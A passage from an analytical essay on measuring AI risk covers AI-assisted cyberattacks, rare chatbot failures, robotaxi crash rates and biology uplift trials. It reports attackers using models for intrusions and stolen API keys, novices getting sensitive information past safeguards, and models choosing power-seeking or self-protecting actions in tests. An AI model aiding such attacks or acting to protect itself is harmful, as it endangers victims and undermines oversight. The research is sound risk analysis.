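Carlini and colleagues mostly forecast new victims, and they assume the attacker is a capable criminal group that already runs ransomware or large phishing campaigns. They exclude state espionage because a state can already afford to attack any target it chooses. In May 2025 they also thought that models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and that some of the attacks they described cost too much for wide use.

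### What a break-in can cost now

Their view of what models can do is now out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Earlier test networks contained a deliberately planted weak route for the model to find, but this one did not. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

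| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive had expected the models to keep failing on it for much longer. For comparison, a human expert would need 20 hours for the institute's earlier, easier network, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour.

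The test measures hacking ability rather than actual crime. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI reports that, with the safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky.

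By Carlini and colleagues' formula, a $168 attack is worth making on any firm that would pay a ransom of a few hundred dollars. A real criminal also has to get past the network's defenders, negotiate, launder the money and risk prison. These difficulties now matter far more than the price of the model, and although cheaper AI may reduce some of them, it doesn't change the prison sentence a criminal risks.

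A closed model's safeguards matter less once an open-weight model has the same ability, because users can easily get around the safeguards on an open-weight model, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out. If the lag in hacking ability stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, between March and June 2027. That forecast may be too early, because the AI Security Institute warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the larger jumps that closed models made later in 2026.

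### Who the intruders are

AI adds to the volume effect when an established gang uses it to break into three companies a week instead of one, and it changes the composition of users when it enables someone who could not have broken into any company before. Both can lead to the same number of break-ins, but they call for different responses, since police may already know the gang.

Several of the intruders in Anthropic's report were experienced. Some were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attack went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations,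 and a thief who had specialised in hotel booking and payment companies before turning to AI firms.

Other cases look more like the work of new entrants. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic believes a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It is unclear how much skill the activist started with. The activist used specialised tools, but Claude helped write and test at least some of them.

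Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, but not amateurs. They were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. People with that background were breaking into computers long before language models existed.

#### Do experienced criminals still dominate?

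The evidence is indirect, but most of it points to established groups. In Anthropic's report, the largest thefts came from such groups. ShinyHunters affiliates got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and a Russian operation took more than 300,000 national identity records from one agency in North Africa. A lone activist's haul was smaller than either. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. They can show that a kind of offender exists, but not how common it is. Anthropic also can't see people who use other developers' models or run their own.

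*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

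Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the share would rise with no change in crime if investigators learned to gather more detail on serious cases. Because it is a share of banned accounts, it could also rise while the number of dangerous users stayed the same, if Anthropic caught fewer minor offenders.

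The requests also changed, which is harder to explain away. In the second half of the year, more users with low or moderate skills wanted help with live operations inside someone else's network. Earlier, they had mostly wanted help with preparation. Requests for help with live operations were still uncommon. Over the whole year, 69% of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop tools, usually malicious software, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Some of the others may never have attacked anyone.

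Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation. AI may help beginners nearly as much as experts, or the skill ratings may have been poor. Claude rated skill from what users typed, and an expert who types short, lazy instructions may look like a beginner.

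These sources give fairly good evidence that existing criminals work faster and that some less skilled people now attempt things they could not do before. They give much weaker evidence on how many new offenders there are. Counts of victims by size would help test Carlini and colleagues' forecast about small targets. The ShinyHunters cases fit that forecast only partly, because the customers lost data through their software company, which was itself a worthwhile target. One affiliate also searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in them. No person could do that by hand, but the affiliate used an ordinary scanning program.

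#### Criminals who don't pay

Some criminals avoid paying for AI by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. The French-speaking activist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Thieves like these pay nothing for the model, so *p* is zero whatever the developer charges, and a higher price would keep out honest students before it kept out the thieves. The activity also appears in the developer's records under the real customer's name, which reduces *q*, the chance of punishment.

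Criminals now sell stolen access to AI, and their victims include people looking for cheap AI. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised discounted access to Claude. The group sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software those customers had installed also stole their real Claude accounts, which the group sold to other dealers.

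## Do low failure rates per use still mean safety at large scale?

Developers usually describe the risks of ordinary, non-criminal AI use as a rate, such as failures per prompt, distressed users per week or crashes per mile. Such a rate can stay accurate after use has grown a thousandfold, but only if testers could measure it properly initially and the new uses resemble the old ones. Driverless taxis meet these conditions much better than chatbots, which often fail both.

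### What a small test can miss

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. A test of 3,000 prompts would have a 99.7% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would give about 1,000 of them daily. If the rate were one in 1,000, the same test would still find none about 5% of the time, so a tester who finds none can be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, the service would give a million dangerous answers a day.

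*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a small test. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it has refused a hundred times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore estimated each prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even if the chatbot passes the whole test, some prompts will have come closer to causing a failure than others.

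They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. It is roughly what to expect from the riskiest of *n* prompts. The researchers found that it tends to follow the pattern

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants. They estimate both by fitting a straight line to suitably transformed values for the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts this kind of pattern under fairly general conditions.

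For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-riskiest has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer and the riskiest has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts stands in for the riskiest of 100, so the exponent shrank by a third when *n* rose from 100 to 1,000. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold rise.

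| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure. The chance of at least one harmful answer in a million prompts is higher than one in 15, because the smaller risks from all the other prompts add up.

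#### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close.

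The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten) on average across all settings. If 72% of them were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of those large misses must involve tiny probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

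Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted any that contained key information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. They also tried 100,000 sets of instructions that had no harmful purpose and gave a model an ordinary job in fields such as sales or medicine. The method predicted fairly well how likely the worst instructions were to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-protecting action, though only in multiple-choice questions.

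A factor of ten is a wide margin of error in engineering, but it is far better than a 1,000-prompt test with no failures, which gives the developer no estimate at all. The larger uncertainty is how far the forecasts can be extrapolated. Jones and colleagues checked them for use up to about a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody knows whether the trend stays linear that far.

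#### Why new users break the forecast

The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same mix as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues forecast the effect of a change in the number of prompts (the volume effect) but not in the kind of prompts (the composition effect). They acknowledge that people may start using models in new settings.

Suppose a free version of a chatbot attracts people who ask whether they can safely mix their medicines, and that they send one prompt in 10,000. A test based on the old users' prompts would include none of theirs, and even a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from all users would miss them about 90% of the time. The line would then be fitted to the ten riskiest prompts from other people, and the forecast would leave out the new group's risks. At a billion prompts a day, that group would send 100,000. If the newcomers instead asked mostly harmless questions,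 the forecast would overstate the risk. The risk from people who deliberately try to defeat safeguards is even harder to forecast, because they change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

A developer can reduce the problem by drawing test prompts from recent use. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the riskiest prompts continuously after release, which would give some warning as the mix of prompts changes. Both methods require the developer to see the prompts, so they don't help with an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

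### From people in distress to harm

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, which is about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people. This figure counts people in distress. To work out how much harm ChatGPT causes, an analyst would also need to know how many of them got a bad reply, and how many of those ended up worse off than they would have been without ChatGPT. Some people may be better off, for instance if ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line they would not otherwise have called.

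OpenAI reports that its updated model gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to 1.2 million people to estimate that 108,000 a week get a bad reply, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even a direct count of bad replies would depend on who was judging, since clinicians who rated replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

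The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI says that to find most of the conversations that matter, it has to tolerate some false alarms, as doctors do when they screen for a rare disease. Suppose the true share of users is 0.10%, or 800,000 people, and the detection system finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it flags 1.2 million people, almost half of them by mistake. A system that misses many cases would instead undercount.

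No one can turn the weekly figure into an exact yearly one. The yearly total must lie somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people are in distress every week, and 62 million, if they are different people each week.

The measured rate also depends on whether a developer counts people or messages, and OpenAI, to its credit, published both. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, which The Decoder converted to about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Counting messages therefore gives a rate five to seven times lower than counting people for the same events.

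If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users and the rate stayed the same, 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. The rate might well change, since later users may be more or less troubled than earlier ones. OpenAI also warns that its methods are still developing and that future measurements may not be comparable, so a different figure in a later year could reflect a new way of counting as easily as a change in the users.

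### Software flaws

Attackers exploit only a small share of the software flaws that researchers record, but the number of recorded flaws has risen very fast. If attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws each year, and the number recorded grows from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000.

Early attacks have not followed this pattern, which would be a pure volume effect. The security firm VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year. The comparable figures were 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The count stayed level while the number of recorded flaws grew sharply, so the share exploited early fell.

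One likely reason the count stayed level is that attackers had limited time and concentrated on the most profitable flaws. Finding more flaws doesn't give attackers more capacity to exploit them, although AI agents might. Flaws found with AI's help do not seem less dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck describes as close to the overall rate. With only 14 cases, the true share could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

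The exploited share also depends on how long attackers have had to exploit the flaws. By the end of 2025, they had exploited about 1% of the flaws recorded that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), and that share will have grown since. The count of exploited flaws also depends on record-keeping. It rose sharply from 2024, largely because a few security companies began recording more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for building websites.

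A recorded flaw doesn't add exposure to risk as another prompt or mile does, because it was already in the software. Recording it gives engineers a chance to fix it, so a doubling of recorded flaws could reduce total harm if engineers fix them before attackers use them. But 100,000 flaws in a year would be about 274 a day, and defenders would have to spend time deciding which are urgent, including time on flaws that attackers never use.

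### Driverless taxis

The strongest case for a per-use figure comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its crash rates per mile. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024 injury crashes. Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. It had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

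| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rates vary more than threefold between cities, but Waymo's vary only 1.7-fold. A per-use figure is most trustworthy when harm varies little between settings, and by that standard Waymo's is unusually good.

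Waymo adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised them to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The average drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

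The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, the reduction was 68%. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

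Waymo's figures also apply to new customers better than a chatbot's do. A passenger chooses where to go but not how the car drives, so a careless passenger is about as safe as a careful one. When Waymo opened its Nashville service to 13- to 17-year-olds, the software still did the driving (Waymo, 2026). Waymo also decides which streets its cars may use and can change the software in every car.

The drawback of shared software is that every car can have the same fault. In November 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had already issued a software recall in 2025, and the regulator is examining whether it worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus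 stop signs*). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the fix was in place, and that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The fleet was growing, so the number of incidents per mile may have fallen even though the problem continued. But a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate, so a low crash rate can't rule out this kind of fault.

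#### Extra trips

A low crash rate per mile reduces total crashes only if Waymo's miles replace enough human driving. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold doesn't follow from its crash rates. If each Waymo mile replaces *m* human-driven miles, injury crashes fall when

*m* × 3.77 > 0.67,

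which means *m* must be above 0.18. If Waymo replaced no human driving at all, its first mile would already add risk. If it replaced all of it, total mileage could grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level.

Empty driving lowers *m*. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025, and found that about 54% of them carried a passenger. If every passenger would otherwise have driven the same distance, *m* is 0.54, and Waymo prevents about two-thirds of the injury crashes those drivers would have had. If only a third of the passenger miles replace driving, and the other passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, *m* is 0.18 and the benefit disappears. In Los Angeles, where human drivers have fewer injury crashes, about two-thirds of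 the passenger miles would have to replace driving for Waymo not to increase injury crashes.

The figures look better for passengers who switch from Uber or Lyft. Human ride-hailing drivers also cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, so replacing one of their trips removes empty miles too and raises *m* to about 0.9. But *Waymo Means Way Mo Cars According to Uber Docs* (2026), from Streetsblog NYC, which campaigns against car traffic, reports that Uber's own trips increased where Waymo arrived. Uber has an interest in telling investors this, and Waymo's passengers may otherwise have driven their own cars.

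A New York report described in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026) estimates that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if the number of other taxi trips didn't fall. At Waymo's present injury crash rate, those miles would add about 72 injury crashes a year. If the robotaxis replaced Uber and Lyft trips instead, total mileage would still rise because robotaxis drive empty more often, but injury crashes would probably fall.

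Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce traffic, but its own passengers rarely share, and its trips in California carry an average of 1.4 people. Enough of these passengers would probably have gone by car otherwise for Waymo to reduce injuries, but nobody can confirm this from crash data alone. A survey asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled would help more than crash data from another hundred million miles. The question is becoming more important because Waymo's Californian mileage grew by an average of 15% a month over the period Abdelhalim studied, a rate of more than fivefold a year.

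#### New places and new operators

Waymo's published comparison covers ordinary streets in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. It has since recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. That failure could not have been predicted from a rate measured on city streets. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

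The rate applies to Waymo's cars, not to driverless cars in general. In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the average human rate in Waymo's data, ordinary drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, and about a one-in-four chance of having none. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with reasonable confidence that its cars have fewer of them than the average human driver, and about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show the same for serious crashes.

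Outsiders may not be able to make such a comparison as the industry grows. IIHS points out that American rules require driverless car companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without the mileage.

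## Do claims about uplift and marginal risk hold when the users change?

Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can compare their rate with and without AI, so developers measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. They also estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing technology allows. Because an uplift figure covers one person's attempt and a marginal-risk figure covers one release, both can be correct and still be poor guides to total harm if a model brings in many new users or more releases follow.

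### What uplift trials have found

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI system and the internet, give others only the internet, and set everyone the same task. The task is a safe substitute for part of the work of making a weapon.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe what was then the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They paid 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to work on five tasks over eight weeks. Three of the tasks were core steps in making a virus. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

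Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The margin of error on the difference runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to about seven points better, and a gain of seven points would have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

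Their other results suggest a modest benefit. In one core task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a gap just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

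Some participants benefited little from the models. Forty percent of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In one task, the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner would have little chance of spotting.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants, all employees who had never worked in a laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, report that three of the five with AI finished the work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without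 AI had succeeded by then, but the successes in its account of the attempts add up to two.

Beginners gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no more than half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

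Planning exercises also show gains. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to people who had used Claude 4 models than to those who had used only the internet. The company had found no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot, but the pilot had only eight participants, and both groups did well on the fairly basic tasks.

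In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported trials in which biologists with doctorates used AI models to write a laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 users may have done better than Opus 4.6 users because they had four days instead of three, or by chance, since each group had only 10 to 12 people. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and the graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

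AI clearly helps people answer questions and write plans, but the evidence that it helps beginners in a laboratory is weak. The laboratory trials also used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they give little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

### The people a trial leaves out

Trial participants differ from attackers in ways that could make the results too high or too low. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they barred participants from studying at home and stopped after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could practise for years.

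The effect may also depend on how much the user already knows, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that finds mixed evidence on laboratory uplift. Experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill a specific gap, while beginners still lack practical skills.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, worked on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease experts and scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists. In separate tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its errors, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. A model can therefore bring a trained biologist close to a specialist's level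 without doing the same for a beginner, so the average uplift measured for one kind of user can't be applied to the other.

Trials also take longer than the gap between model releases. In an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial by Hong and colleagues, notes that AI companies launched four leading models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models.

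### From one attempt to total harm

To turn uplift into risk, an analyst has to multiply the chance of success by the number of attempts and the harm per success. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack and 1% succeed, which is one success a year. If AI raises the success rate to 2%, there are two, and a trial could measure that doubling. But if the same AI also raises the number of people who try to 1,000, there are 20 successes, and a trial that assigns people to attempt the task can't detect the rise in attempts. The newcomers may also be less able. If only 0.5% of the 900 newcomers succeed, while the original 100 still succeed at 2%, there are 6.5 successes a year. The average success rate has then fallen from 1% to 0.65%, even though harm has risen more than sixfold.

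*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this reasoning to an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Its model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make the virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the risk with existing tools and with a hypothetical AI that coaches people in laboratory work and planning.

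| Group | People | Able to make a virus: now | With the AI coach | Would try in a year, per million: now | With the AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

After allowing for those who would be caught, the number of people able to make a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

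The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because almost all the newcomers are graduates and others, whom Righetti considers much less likely to try than specialists. The composition effect reduces the average danger per capable person by about a third, but the volume effect outweighs this reduction. Righetti also assumes that AI would make people in the two larger groups twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the inputs in the table give a yearly risk of roughly 0.6%.

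No laboratory trial can check how often people would make the attempt. At a rate of 0.03 per million a year, a trial of 153 graduates would have to be run more than 200,000 times to include, on average, one person who would try that year. Righetti relied on past cases, comparisons with other fields and expert judgement, so the results are uncertain. The 1% estimate has a range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave a somewhat lower median estimate, in which the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

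Righetti's model assumes a much larger gain than the laboratory trial found. It assumes that an AI coach would enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus, while the upper end of the margin of error in Hong and colleagues' main result is about seven points. The trial's tasks were also simpler than the complete process. Righetti's higher figures are therefore a forecast of what a better AI might do, and an AI model from mid-2025 probably fell well short of that.

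Forecasters expect the risk to respond less strongly to skill. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of whom had expected the trial to find far more uplift than it did. When asked to suppose that a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in beginners' success rate thus only about doubled the forecast risk. The forecast also covered laboratory accidents, which a better-informed beginner would hardly affect, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

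#### How much access matters

Estimates like these can help us judge how serious a known lapse was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. If they were like Righetti's science graduates, one of them would try to make a virus about once every 700 years. But a small group that people can choose to join may be more dangerous than a large random one. Someone who wanted an unfiltered model could have applied for the job, and many of the outside firms that vetted contractors could not have screened that person out.

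The cyber-risk models from SaferAI and others, described in the first section, use similar arithmetic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides attacks into 14 types of activity and finds that AI helps most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Cyberattacks happen every day, so investigators can check at least some of the assumptions about attempts, whereas Righetti has to estimate the rate of an event that may never have happened.

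Anthropic's threat reports use "uplift" more broadly to mean how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, taking into account the speed, scale and depth of the operation. This measure is closer to the total harm, but it covers only the people the company caught, and it still requires guessing what they would have done without AI.

### People whom no penalty deters

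Rare attackers matter most for a technology that lets one person kill many people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to build at home. Laws and threats would deter nearly everyone, but Bostrom argues that a large population would include a few people who would use such a weapon whatever the incentives, for example out of hatred, despair or religious conviction. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

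These people value destruction so highly that the expected penalty, *qF*, doesn't matter in the condition *v* > *p* + *t* + *m* + *qF*. They are held back only if they can't afford the weapon, can't learn to make it or can't get the materials. If one person in ten million is like this and 100,000 people could make the weapon, there is about a 1% chance that the group includes such a person. If 100 million people could make it, the expected number is ten. A government could therefore infer almost nothing about the next 100 million people from a clean record among the first 100,000.

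The usual reply is that such people are rare and most fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism research journal, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, trained scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Despite these resources, its nerve gas attack on a crowded, enclosed space killed 13 people, so a lone beginner with a chatbot seems unlikely to kill thousands.

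Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that practical know-how is such a strong barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. Making explosives is different from working with viruses, though, and both sides have picked a case that suits them. The more general weakness in the reply is that AI may also help with whatever else makes attackers fail. Reviewers for Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as very strong at logistics and operational planning, though it also tended to assure users that real obstacles would not be a problem.

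Bostrom's argument is sound for a weapon that anyone can make at home. How well it applies to AI depends on how much AI reduces the remaining obstacles, and the laboratory trials suggest that models from mid-2025 left most of them in place. Governments can also make materials harder to get, which works even against people who don't fear punishment.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model can show high uplift in a trial and still add little danger if similar help is already available elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, makes this point. Critics of open-weight models had shown that the models would help with harmful requests, but had often not checked whether a search engine or a closed model would help just as much. Kapoor and his colleagues thought this unfairly attributed existing risks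 to open models.

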